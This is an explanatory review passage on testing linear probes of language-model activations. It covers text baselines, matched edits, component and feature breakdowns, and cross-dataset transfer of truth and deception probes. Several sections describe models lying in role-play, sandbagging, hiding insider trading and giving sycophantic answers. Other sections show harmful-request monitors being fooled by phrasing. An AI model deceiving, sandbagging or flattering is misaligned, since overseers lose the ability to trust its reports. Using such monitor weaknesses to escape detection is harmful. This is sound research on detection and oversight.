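The networks' own answers did get worse on the noisier studies. Their error had been within 3% of the error of an ideal calculation that knows τ², but on these studies it was more than twice the ideal in every network that had learned the task. The stable normalised score therefore describes what a probe could read, and doesn't show that the networks used it equally well.

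#### Published probes compared with the text

Garg also calculated floors for four well-known probing results. The table gives R² for places and accuracy for the rest, with normalised scores computed before rounding:

| What the probe predicts | Floor | Probe | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide (Llama-2-70B) | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Location of places in New York City (Llama-2-70B) | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
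| Othello board as black, white, empty (linear) | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello board as mine, yours, empty (linear) | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Truth, trained on number comparisons and tested on translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| User's gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| User's education | 0.97 | 0.96 | −0.24 |

For places, the baseline used only the spelling of the name. Worldwide, it scored a surprisingly high 0.61, but the probe scored much higher. In New York City, the baseline did about as well as the probe, plausibly because the place names there contain boroughs and numbers.

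For Othello-GPT, the model trained on game moves, the floor came from a nonlinear classifier that used who had placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but ignored all flips. It reached 0.80. The linear probe for absolute colours reached 0.74, which gives a normalised score of (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30, so its accuracy is no evidence that the model keeps track of flips. This score overstates the deficit because it compares a linear probe with a nonlinear classifier. With a linear classifier, the floor is 0.76 and the normalised score is −0.07. The conclusion is the same, since adding the activations to the placement features didn't improve a linear probe at all.

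With "mine" and "yours" as labels, the linear probe closed 92% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy, which supports Nanda and colleagues' account of how the model encodes the board. A nonlinear probe for absolute colours closed only 45% of the gap, but Garg trained it on fewer positions than Li and colleagues had used. Li and colleagues' probe was right on 98.3% of squares, which would close roughly 90% of the gap from the same baseline.

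Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained truth probes on Llama 2's activations for true and false statements. An n-gram classifier trained and tested only on number comparisons was right 97% to 99% of the time, because the wording of the numbers largely decides the answer. For example, a statement that begins "ninety-five is larger than" is usually true. High accuracy on this data set is therefore weak evidence for a truth direction. On Spanish–English translations, the n-gram classifier trained on number comparisons scored only 0.49, while the probe reached 0.97. Taking the n-gram score as the floor, the probe's normalised score is (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94.

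Probes don't always transfer well. After training on "larger than" statements, the n-gram classifier got every "smaller than" statement wrong, because the cue had reversed. The truth probe for the 13-billion-parameter model was right only 7% of the time, and the probe for the 70-billion-parameter model was right 55% of the time. The smaller model's probe had evidently learned something that reversed along with the wording. Garg doesn't compute normalised scores when the floor is well below chance, because the formula then makes no sense.

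Chen and colleagues (2024) reported that probes could read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat's activations, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. An n-gram classifier on the same conversations reached 0.92 to 0.98. When the baseline is this close to perfect, a difference of one or two points changes the normalised score a lot, so raw accuracy is the better guide, and by that measure the probes have almost no advantage. Language models wrote these conversations while playing users with a given attribute, so the wording revealed the attribute. Llama-2-Chat may still have a model of its users, but testing that would take conversations in which the wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

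#### Limits of the normalised score

A normalised score is only as reliable as the floor and ceiling used to compute it. For Othello the ceiling is 1, because the moves determine the board. For the other language-model results nobody knows the ceiling, so Garg set it to 1, which makes positive scores too low if the true ceiling is lower. The published floors may make the scores too high, because a better text classifier would raise the floor. With possible errors in both directions, only large differences in the scores deserve much weight.

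The choice of floor matters even more. If the Othello floor uses only the square's position and the move number, it drops to 0.62, and the linear probe's score for absolute colours rises from −0.30 to +0.33. Both scores are correct, but only a comparison with the richer floor tests whether the model tracks flips. Garg recommends choosing the floor before looking at the probe scores, and reporting several floors when there is no obvious choice. The method is new, and other researchers have not yet tested it widely.

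### Text and length baselines for reasoning probes

Models that write out long chains of reasoning produce a lot of text that a baseline can use. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, compared probes with baselines that use this text on hard mathematics problems, using Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They decided beforehand that a probe had to beat the best baseline's AUROC by 0.05 to count as using information in the activations.

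The first task was to predict whether the final answer was correct. The baseline was a classifier that used eleven features of the written reasoning, such as sentence length and the frequency of checking and backtracking.

| Model | Text baseline | Probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.036 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.773 | 0.809 | 0.037 |

Eleven text features account for most of the probe's AUROC of 0.81, so that score alone is not clear evidence of an internal sense of correctness. With a ceiling of 1, Garg's formula would give about 0.16 for both models. Adding the probe's score to the text features improved the prediction, so the probe isn't redundant, but the gain was smaller than the margin the researchers had set.

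The other task was to find the step at which a failed solution became unrecoverable. To label these steps, Subhnil and colleagues had the model continue from many points in its reasoning and counted how often it still reached the right answer. This step usually came late, at a median of 70% of the way through for the smaller model and 75% for the larger. A rule that always picks a step at a fixed fraction of the total length is therefore a strong baseline. For the smaller model, it came within two steps of the right one in 46.9% of cases. A probe trained to find the step scored 46.3% and did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. The average of five such probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points in one of two training set-ups. For the larger model, the researchers tested only one type of probe, which scored 42.9% at best against 50.3% for the rule.

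The activations may still contain the information despite these results. The labels rest on only 4 to 16 continuations from each point, so many may be off by a few steps. For about half of the solutions, the activation recorded for the final step came from an earlier step. Nobody knows how well a perfect probe could have done on these labels, so the experiment provides simple baselines for comparison but no estimate of the best possible score.

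## Finding which cues a probe relies on

A probe that beats its baselines may still rely on a shortcut. Methods for explaining other classifiers also work on probes, but a probe's inputs are the entries of an activation, which have no names. A researcher can therefore edit the text, rerun the language model and check whether the probe's prediction changes, or break the probe's direction into parts that people can describe.

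### Matched edits

A matched edit changes only one property of an existing text, so that the original and the edited version form a contrastive pair. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) used such edits in *False Sense of Security* to test probes that detect harmful requests. Each probe learned to separate one collection of harmful requests from one collection of ordinary instructions, using the activation of the last token. Accuracy exceeded 98% on held-out requests from the same collections.

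The researchers then had GPT-4o, a language model, replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length. "How to make a bomb", for example, became "How to make a bread". In a further step, GPT-4o rephrased these harmless requests. The table gives the probes' accuracy on two of the collections, AdvBench and HarmBench:

| Model | Collection | Original requests | Harmless content, same phrasing | Harmless content, rephrased |
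|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

The edited requests are all harmless, so an accuracy of 24.4% means the probe still labelled 75.6% of them malicious. Across all four collections that Wang and colleagues edited, accuracy fell to between 8% and 37%. Two other types of classifier trained on Gemma's activations, logistic regression and a small neural network, also scored only about 23% to 30% on the harmless edits. The neural network did somewhat better than the original probe after rephrasing, though (90.2%, against 82.7%).

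Single words also affected the probes, which gave false alarms on 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process".

The rephrasing result is harder to interpret because the table has no harmful requests in new phrasing. A probe that labels everything harmless unless it resembles the malicious training examples would also do well on the last column. The probes seem to have had some of this tendency, since those that Wang and colleagues trained on other collections of harmful requests labelled at most 30.5% of the HarmBench requests malicious. The recovery after rephrasing is therefore good evidence that the probes depend on phrasing, but not that they recognise harmless content.

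The edits were also imperfect. The instructions to GPT-4o were to use harmless words that look or sound like the originals, and they included "lauder clothes" as a replacement for "launder money". A language model might treat "lauder" as a misspelling of "launder", so its activations could still reflect the original meaning.

Wang and colleagues blame the probes rather than the language models. When they asked three models directly whether the original requests were malicious, the models were right 96.5% to 100% of the time. But a classifier can mostly sort those requests by their wording, so asking the models about the edited requests would be more informative.

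### Comparing answers instead of accuracies

Wang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on n-gram counts. These classifiers were right 84% to 100% of the time, and usually more than 95%. Because n-gram counts alone work this well, a probe's accuracy of 99% is weak evidence that it detects harm. But the probe may not use the same words as the n-gram classifier, since equally accurate classifiers can rely on different cues, as the snow and muzzle classifiers did.

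A better test is whether surface features predict the probe's answers, including its mistakes. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek et al., 2026) applied this test to probes that predict whether a model could drop a step from its mathematical reasoning and still reach the right answer. The probes were right about 80% to 84% of the time. Their predictions correlated only weakly with each feature tested, such as the step's position, its length, the amount of arithmetic in it and stock phrases like "let me check". A regression on all the features together was substantially less accurate than the probes. These cues are therefore unlikely to explain the probes' predictions, but the probes could still rely on a cue that wasn't tested.

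Accuracy also depends on the threshold. Suppose two probes have a threshold of 0 and give these scores to three kinds of request:

| | Ordinary instructions | Harmless edits | Harmful originals | Accuracy on the edits | AUROC, originals against edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | −3 | 1 | 3 | 0% | 1 |
| Probe B | −3 | 3 | 3 | 0% | 0.5 |

Both probes label every edited request malicious. But probe A always gives the harmful version a higher score, and raising its threshold to 2 would correct all its mistakes. Probe B doesn't respond to the content, so no threshold would help.

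Wang and colleagues report only accuracy for the edited requests, which can't distinguish these cases. Their results show that the probes are unreliable at the threshold they learned, but they could still carry some information about harm, since removing the harmful content changed the classification of a minority of requests. With matched pairs, a researcher can count how often the harmful version scores higher than the harmless one.

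### Breaking the direction into components

Matched edits can test only the cues that a researcher has thought of. Taking the probe's direction apart may suggest others. One way is to use principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the training activations vary along them. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the components and h is an activation, measured from the average, a probe's score is

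score = b + c₁(p₁·h) + c₂(p₂·h) + …

where each c is the probe's weight on one component. Multiplying a weight by the standard deviation along its component shows how much that component typically moves the score.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) applied this to a deception probe for Llama 3.1 8B. They trained it on 231 responses from role-play scenarios in which the model had a chance to lie, and kept the first 100 components. They then tested it on other kinds of deception. In one data set, the model acts as a trader and decides whether to admit using inside information. In another, it deliberately underperforms on some tasks (sandbagging).

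The components the probe relied on most were not the ones that worked on other data sets. A new probe restricted to the most heavily weighted components transferred about as well as the original, which reached AUROCs of only 0.706 and 0.606 on these two data sets. Many of these components seemed to reflect surface features of the role-play answers, such as an explicit "No" or a forceful tone.

To find better components without using the new data sets, Yoo and Skapars had GPT-5-mini read the eight role-play responses that scored highest on each component and the eight that scored lowest. GPT-5-mini described how the two groups differed and rated from 1 to 10 how useful that difference would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component received a rating above 6. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 that received a 6 in two separate runs and trained a new probe on them, using only the role-play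 data.

| Components available to the probe | Insider-trading report (AUROC) | Sandbagging (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 chosen from their descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Chosen with labelled examples of the new kind | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The last row gives a rough upper limit for this kind of selection. Choosing by description closed 78% of the gap to that limit for insider trading but only 25% for sandbagging, where the resulting probe is still poor. On a third data set, the original probe already scored 0.874, so there was little room to improve.

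The 19 components also did better than the other 81 together, and much better on these two data sets than the 19 with the most variance. The descriptions therefore seem to have been informative, but they were far from perfect. One component was useful for both insider trading and sandbagging, although GPT-5-mini had rated it 3 because it seemed to contrast medical leave with project updates. The experiment covers only one model and one training set, which had just 59 honest responses. Yoo and Skapars acknowledge that they didn't remove the components from the model's activations to check that the components carry the contrasts in their descriptions.

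### Sparse-autoencoder features

A principal component can mix several unrelated properties. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate them. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + a constant

Each d is a feature's direction and each z is its strength in this activation, which is zero for most features. Multiplying both sides by a probe's weights w gives

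w·h ≈ z₁(w·d₁) + z₂(w·d₂) + … + a constant

so w·dᵢ shows how strongly feature i pushes the probe's score.

Suppose a harmful-request probe has a constant of −1.5. On the request about a bomb, a feature for "how to" questions has strength 3 and a push of 0.8, and a feature for explosives has strength 2 and a push of 0.3. The score is 2.4 + 0.6 − 1.5 = 1.5. Replacing the bomb with bread removes the 0.6 from the explosives feature but leaves a score of 0.9, so the probe still answers "malicious". With this breakdown, a researcher could have seen that the probe depends on phrasing before editing any requests.

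One can also train a probe directly on the feature strengths. Tyagi and Heimersheim define a linear version that uses only a small subset of the features. If the features are labeled correctly, a person can read this probe term by term, much like the additive pneumonia model. It isn't necessarily more accurate, since Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that such probes did not consistently improve on simpler ones, including probes trained on principal components.

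The labels need testing too, because people or language models usually write them after looking at the texts in which a feature is strongest. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes a test for features that supposedly represent reasoning. It inserts a few of the tokens that activate a feature most into texts that contain no reasoning, and measures whether the feature becomes stronger. If a few words are enough to activate it, the label "reasoning" overstates what the feature represents. The breakdown into features is also approximate, because a sparse autoencoder doesn't reproduce activations exactly and the probe may use something that it leaves out.

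A simpler way to read a direction is the logit lens, which multiplies it by the matrix that turns the model's last activation into token scores. This gives a list of the words the direction would make more likely. Nikankin and colleagues tried it on their probes for important reasoning steps and found nothing informative. Their probes were small neural networks that read all layers at once, so there was no single direction to read. Even for a linear probe, an uninformative list would be weak evidence that the direction is meaningless, because a model could represent which steps matter without making any particular word more likely.

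### Tracing a probe's score back through the model

The methods so far describe the probe's direction. Another approach is to find which earlier parts of the model's computation produced a high score on a given text.

*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) examines which cues probes use to identify the relation between two names, such as parent and child. The probes read the outputs of attention heads just before the model writes the second name, and the best ones were right about 90% of the time in a test with five possible relations. Each attention head's output is a weighted sum over the current and earlier tokens, and a linear probe's score is a weighted sum of those outputs. If the attention weights stay fixed, the score splits exactly into one share per token. Using these shares, Popovič and Färber found that only a small fraction of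 the probes' errors were consistent with reliance on particular words.

A token's share doesn't measure the effect of its word alone, because by the middle layers the vector at "mother" includes information from the words before it. Popovič and Färber also stress that the shares explain the probe's decision, not the language model's computation.

#### Graphs that end at a probe

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced probe scores further back. They trained difference-of-means probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness on two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each concept they chose a layer where the average score of positive examples rose steeply, because a layer where a probe is accurate may only carry information that earlier layers computed.

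They then replaced the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it uses a dictionary of sparse features, but it reproduces the MLPs' outputs instead of the activations. A feature that appears in one layer can contribute to MLP outputs in all later layers. They held the attention weights and the rescaling fixed at their values for the prompt, so a small change in one feature has a linear effect on later features. This let them calculate how much each feature contributes to another and draw a graph with features as nodes and influences as edges. Finally, they discarded weak influences, keeping the features that together account for 80% of the effect on the target.

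Researchers usually build such graphs to explain why a model predicts a particular next token. Palit and colleagues replaced that target with the probe's score. For each prompt they built one graph of each kind and then removed three groups of features from the model: those found only in the probe's graph, those found only in the token's graph, and those found in both. The table gives the average probe score, with the share of prompts for which the model's top next token changed:

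| Model and concept | Score before | Probe-only features removed | Token-only features removed | Shared features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, toxicity | 102.52 | 41.28 (0%) | 101.82 (100%) | 36.50 (38%) |
| Gemma, sentiment | 28.31 | −12.11 (0%) | 28.70 (100%) | 0.57 (30%) |
| Gemma, reasoning | −21.44 | −16.39 (0%) | −20.91 (92%) | −11.24 (17%) |
| Gemma, truthfulness | 41.87 | 29.84 (25%) | 41.84 (100%) | 2.93 (67%) |
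| Llama, toxicity | 0.43 | −0.10 (0%) | 0.43 (100%) | 0.67 (78%) |
| Llama, sentiment | −0.47 | 2.40 (0%) | −0.48 (100%) | 0.45 (25%) |
| Llama, reasoning | 0.60 | 0.39 (0%) | 0.57 (100%) | −0.33 (58%) |
| Llama, truthfulness | 0.11 | 0.11 (0%) | 0.09 (100%) | 0.08 (17%) |

For toxicity in Gemma, removing about 190 probe-only features lowered the probe's score by 60% without changing any next token. Removing about 350 token-only features changed every next token but hardly affected the probe's score. Each result is a partial control for the other, because general damage to the model should have affected both measures.

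The evidence does not fully support Palit and colleagues' conclusion that a model represents a concept and produces its output by separate mechanisms. They sorted the features by estimated effect on the two targets, so some separation was to be expected. The removals mainly confirm that the graphs' estimates of those effects were good. Many features were also in both graphs, and removing these often changed both the score and the next token.

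The results for truthfulness are weaker. In Gemma, removing the probe-only features lowered the score by only 29% and changed a quarter of the next tokens, while removing the shared features lowered the score by 93%. In Llama, the truth probe was only 55.2% accurate at the chosen layer, and its graph had about 11 probe-only features. Removing them had no effect, which is unsurprising because the probe barely beat chance.

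Llama's sentiment probe is another odd case. The prompts were all negative, so the score started below zero, at −0.47. Removing the features raised it to 2.40, far onto the positive side, though Palit and colleagues describe this as a rise towards zero. The removed features clearly affect the score, but one wouldn't expect such a positive score from simply erasing the model's representation of sentiment.

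#### The cues in the graphs

The graphs are more convincing as a way to find cues. Gemma's toxicity probe depended heavily on two features from the first layer, each present in about half of the prompts. One responds to insults about a person's intelligence and the other to expletives and slurs. The training data paired toxic sentences with polite rewrites that kept the topic but removed the slurs, so offensive words were an obvious difference between the classes. This weakens Palit and colleagues' argument that the pairing forced the probe to detect an intent to harm instead of keywords.

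The reasoning probe's data had a similar problem. Its positive examples were questions that require several facts, and its negative examples were trivia questions from another data set. One feature that appeared in 71 of the reasoning graphs and none of the others responds to choices such as "formal or casual". It may detect a type of question common among the positive examples, whether or not the model reasons about it. For truthfulness, one of the most informative features responds to place names, and part of the training data was statements about cities.

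Palit and colleagues also report that the four concept directions are almost perpendicular, with a largest cosine of 0.069, and treat this as a property of the model. However, they had already applied Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, which subtracts from each direction whatever it shares with the earlier ones. For example, (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine of 0.71. Subtracting the shared part turns the second into (0, 1), and the cosine becomes 0. The procedure does this to any set of independent directions, so the result is not evidence about the model. The cosines before processing would be more informative, but they would also need a baseline, because two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02 in magnitude.

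They also found that the shape of a graph, such as how concentrated its influences are, predicts the probe's accuracy at that layer. For Gemma, the rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.91. However, their cross-validation could put neighbouring layers of the same concept on opposite sides of the split, and beyond the early layers, neighbouring layers have nearly the same graph. In Llama, the correlation fell to 0.34 once the researchers removed differences between concepts, and its confidence interval included zero. Graph shape is therefore not yet a reliable substitute for testing a probe on labelled data.

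### A procedure for checking a probe

These methods work best in order of cost, with each one supplying suspects for the next. The harmful-request probe can serve as the example.

The highest-scoring tokens can suggest which cues a probe relies on. If a linear probe averages the activations of a text, its score is also the average of the scores it would give each token separately, so listing the top tokens across many texts takes almost no extra computation. If "how", "to" and "steps" dominate the list, the probe may be relying on phrasing. However, a token's high score may come from an earlier word rather than the token itself. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* isolates the effect of context by comparing token scores for two inputs that differ only in the persona set by the system prompt. Since the scored words are identical, any difference in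 their scores must come from the context.

**Make matched edits.** Wang and colleagues' design needs a fourth version of each request, with harmful content in new phrasing. A probe might then give these average scores:

| | Usual phrasing | New phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 3 | −2 |
| Harmless content | 2 | −3 |

Changing the content moves the score by 1, while changing the phrasing moves it by 5. With a threshold of 0, the probe's answers depend entirely on phrasing, even though the harmful version scores higher in both columns. Both facts are visible in the full table but not in the accuracy on harmless requests alone.

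**Breaking the direction into components or features** can reveal cues that nobody thought to edit. Each component or feature's description suggests a new matched edit. If a component with a large weight seems to represent a forceful tone, the researcher can rewrite requests in a milder tone and see whether the score falls as predicted. Tracing the score with a graph requires a transcoder, which takes a lot of compute to train, so it makes most sense for models that already have one.

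The researcher can retrain the probe on data in which phrasing no longer predicts the label, by adding harmless requests phrased like the original harmful ones and harmful requests phrased in new ways. Retraining takes little compute because the language model stays the same and only has to process the new texts once. However, editing requests to create these examples can introduce a new shortcut. If a language model edits only harmless requests, the new probe can learn to detect that model's style. The model therefore needs to edit some harmful requests too, replacing one harmful item with another.

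The test should use pairs the new probe has not seen, preferably with a different kind of edit. If the probe ranks them correctly, the activations contained the information and the first probe had learned the wrong direction. If it fails, the layer may not represent harm linearly, or there may be too few pairs to learn from. Adding more pairs and trying other layers can help distinguish these explanations.

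## Testing whether a probe works on new kinds of data

New matched pairs usually start from the same source texts as the training pairs, even when they use a different kind of edit. A harder test uses data sets that differ in origin and format. The researcher trains a probe on each data set, tests every probe on every data set and arranges the scores in a square table.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* includes such a table for the open-weight model Gemma 3 27B and three kinds of deception. For instructed lies, a system prompt tells the model to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely. The role-play data have the model deceive in character, and MASK is the benchmark that puts a model under pressure to contradict its own beliefs. The values are AUROCs:

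| Trained on | Tested on instructed lies | Tested on role-play | Tested on MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.00 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | 0.774 | 1.00 | 0.222 |
| MASK | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.00 |

On the diagonal, the training and test examples come from the same data set. These scores are nearly perfect, so the activations contain enough information to separate the classes in all three data sets. A lack of this information therefore can't explain the low scores elsewhere. Each row shows how well one probe transfers to the other data sets. The probe trained on role-play does fairly well on instructed lies, but the probe trained on instructed lies fails on role-play, so transfer in one direction doesn't guarantee transfer in the other.

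A probe that had learned nothing relevant to MASK would have an AUROC of about 0.5 on it. The probe for instructed lies has an AUROC of 0.147, so it rates the honest answer as more deceptive than the deceptive one in about 85% of pairs. It apparently responds to something that accompanies deception in its training data and honesty in MASK. Reversing the probe's sign would raise its AUROC to 0.853, but researchers would need labelled examples from MASK to know to do that.

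A high score on a data set the probe wasn't trained on can also mislead, because the training and test sets may share a shortcut, such as the wording of a system prompt. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so if the probe will be used as an alarm, its error rates also need to be measured on the new data, with the threshold fixed in advance.

### Truth and negation

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained nonlinear classifiers that could tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) found that these classifiers failed on negated versions of the statements. Marks and Tegmark reported linear truth directions that also worked on other topics and sentence structures. Bürger and colleagues (2024) proposed that negation causes trouble because truth lies along two directions, one that works the same way for all statements and one that reverses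 for negated statements.

A little arithmetic shows why probes confuse the two. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The reversing direction then carries t × p:

| Statement | t | p | t × p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | +1 | −1 | −1 |
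| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 |

In these examples, t × p is +1 whenever the city and the country belong together. If all training statements are affirmative, t and t × p are identical, so the training data don't determine how a probe divides its weight between them. If a probe gives t a weight of a and t × p a weight of b, its score is (a + b) × t on affirmative statements and (a − b) × t on negated ones. Any probe with a + b above 0 classifies every training statement correctly. On negated statements, it is always right if a is larger than b and always wrong if b is larger than a.

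How a probe performs on new kinds of data depends on the layer it reads. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, using affirmative sentences about cities and the activation at the final full stop. From layer 4 of 32 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on held-out sentences of the same kind. On negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0. The probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of sentence.

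An AUROC near 0 means the probe almost always ranks false statements above true ones, whereas a probe that simply failed to transfer would score about 0.5. A probe that only detected the word "not" would also score 0.5 on negated sentences, because all of them contain it. The early probes more likely detect whether a city and a country belong together. Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variation lay along each of the two directions. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analyzed, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the general direction dominated. The two-direction picture therefore seems to describe a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed property of the model.

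A researcher who chose a layer by its score on affirmative sentences could have picked any layer from 4 onwards. Only testing on negated sentences showed which of those layers had a usable truth direction.

#### Harder statements

Poulis and colleagues also varied how many steps it takes to check a statement. The easier tasks involved a single fact, its negation or two facts joined by "and". The harder ones required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five cities. Another set contained equations with one, two or three operations.

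At layer 25, the probe trained on single facts transferred well to negations and conjunctions. It also worked for counts over two cities, which the model can check as two separate facts, but not for counts over five. Even a probe trained on two-city counts, which are harder than single facts, had an AUROC of only 0.57 on five-city counts, while a probe trained on five-city counts reached 0.82. So the activations contained information about the longer lists that the two-city probe missed.

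For equations, the explanation may be different. Probes trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three operations, but with one of the prompts, even a probe trained on three operations reached only 0.59 on equations of the same kind, so there was little for any linear probe to find at that layer. The researchers did not compare the probes with the model's own answers, so the low scores may reflect the model's inability to do the arithmetic rather than a limit of truth directions. The harder statements were also longer, which could have affected the probes independently of difficulty.

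#### Instructions in the prompt

Most truth probes use bare statements. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements preceded by "Is the following correct?" and followed by "Answer:". For the three simplest factual tasks, the directions learned with and without the question were almost perpendicular at some layers. Differently worded questions gave similar directions, so the presence of a request for a judgement mattered more than its wording.

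Probes trained on bare statements about single facts lost much of their accuracy at certain layers when the input also included the question. But transfer sometimes improved when both training and testing included the question. Probes trained on one-operation equations had a mean AUROC of 0.96 on the simplest factual tasks without the question and 1.0 with it. For two-operation equations, transfer was weak without an instruction and reached 0.96 with one. A truth probe trained on bare statements therefore needs a new test before use on an assistant that is answering questions.

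### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tested probes on Llama 3.3 70B using statements that differed in the kind of truth involved, whereas the statements about cities and sums differed in difficulty. Its five main data sets cover truth by definition, truth about the world, truth by logic, truth within a fictional story, and ethical acceptability. A probe trained on any one of them worked well on the other four.

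The study also included two unusual kinds of lying. To collect sycophantic lies, the researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions and recorded its answers. They then asked the questions again with a short biography in which the user claimed expertise and stated a preferred answer. They counted a response as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer, and as honest if it kept its original answer. They matched each lie with an honest response to the same question and biography.

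In the other data set, the user tells the model to pretend to be dishonest. A true statement then goes against what the user expects, so the researchers label it a lie and label a false statement honest. This labelling is debatable, but it separates literal truth from meeting the user's expectations, which usually coincide. A probe that tracked literal truth would have an AUROC near 0 on these data, and one that tracked whether the model met those expectations would have an AUROC near 1.

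Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying, which is close to chance. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, which suggests it had partly learned literal truth with the sign reversed. Yet a single probe trained on all the data sets did about as well on each of them as the best probe trained on one data set.

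Some of the distance between sycophancy and the other data sets appeared during post-training. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The researchers suggest that this shift may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but the comparison shows only that the two changes occur together.

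#### Comparing directions

One might hope to predict transfer by measuring the angle between two probes' directions. The ordinary cosine is a poor guide because it counts every dimension equally, including those along which the activations hardly vary. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* therefore weights the cosine by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test data:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_A · Σw_B) / √[(w_A · Σw_A) × (w_B · Σw_B)]

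If two probes have weights w_A = (1, 3) and w_B = (1, −3), their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they appear to point in nearly opposite directions. But if the variance is 100 along the first dimension and 1 along the second, the weighted cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83. It is high because the probes differ only in their weight on the second dimension, which has little effect on their scores.

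Across pairs of data sets, the weighted cosine predicted the transfer AUROC with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. Activations in this model have 8,192 entries, but fewer than 100 dimensions held most of the variation in these data. So nearly perpendicular directions alone are weak evidence that two probes respond to different things, including the directions that Poulis and colleagues found with and without a question.

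The figure of 0.98 is less surprising given that the weighted cosine is exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If the probe trained on the test data set is almost always right, its scores closely follow the labels, so another probe whose scores correlate with those scores will also rank the examples well. The result explains why some probes transfer better than others, but it can't be used to predict how a probe will do on unlabeled data. Computing the weighted cosine requires a probe trained on the new data, and anyone with the labels to train one can measure the transfer directly.

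#### Why failed transfer doesn't rule out a general direction

Many directions can separate the classes in one data set, and training selects one of them. Suppose the activations in data set A are (t, 2t) and those in data set B are (t, −2t), where t is again +1 for true and −1 for false. The difference of means in A points along (1, 2). On B, that direction gives a score of t − 4t = −3t, so the AUROC is 0. The direction (1, 0) works on both data sets, giving a score of t, but training on A alone does not find it. If A and B contribute equally to the training data, the second entries cancel and the difference of means points along (1, 0).

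Success after joint training can mislead in the opposite way. Suppose the activations are (t, 0) in data set C and (0, t) in data set D. The two data sets have no direction in common, but a probe trained on both can classify everything correctly by using (1, 1), the sum of their separate directions. On a third data set with activations (t, −t), its score would always be 0. Joint training on all the kinds of truth and lying therefore shows that one linear probe can classify them all, but not that the model has a single variable for truth. The researchers raise the possibility that their general directions are sums of specific ones.

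They looked for both general and data-set-specific truth directions by repeatedly training a probe and removing the direction it found. The first direction, found using all the data sets together, ranged in accuracy from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading. After removing several such general directions, they trained new probes on one data set at a time. These were still accurate on their own data set but close to chance on the others. The researchers conclude that both kinds of direction exist. However, a direction that works on only one data set could instead reflect a shortcut in that data set. A language model wrote four of the five main data sets, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have introduced such shortcuts.

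A stricter test is to train the probe on all the data sets but one and score it on the one left out. This shows whether varied training data helps the probe on a kind of data it has never seen. The study recommends making the training data as varied as possible, but warns that the probe may still miss new kinds of deception.

### Deception probes

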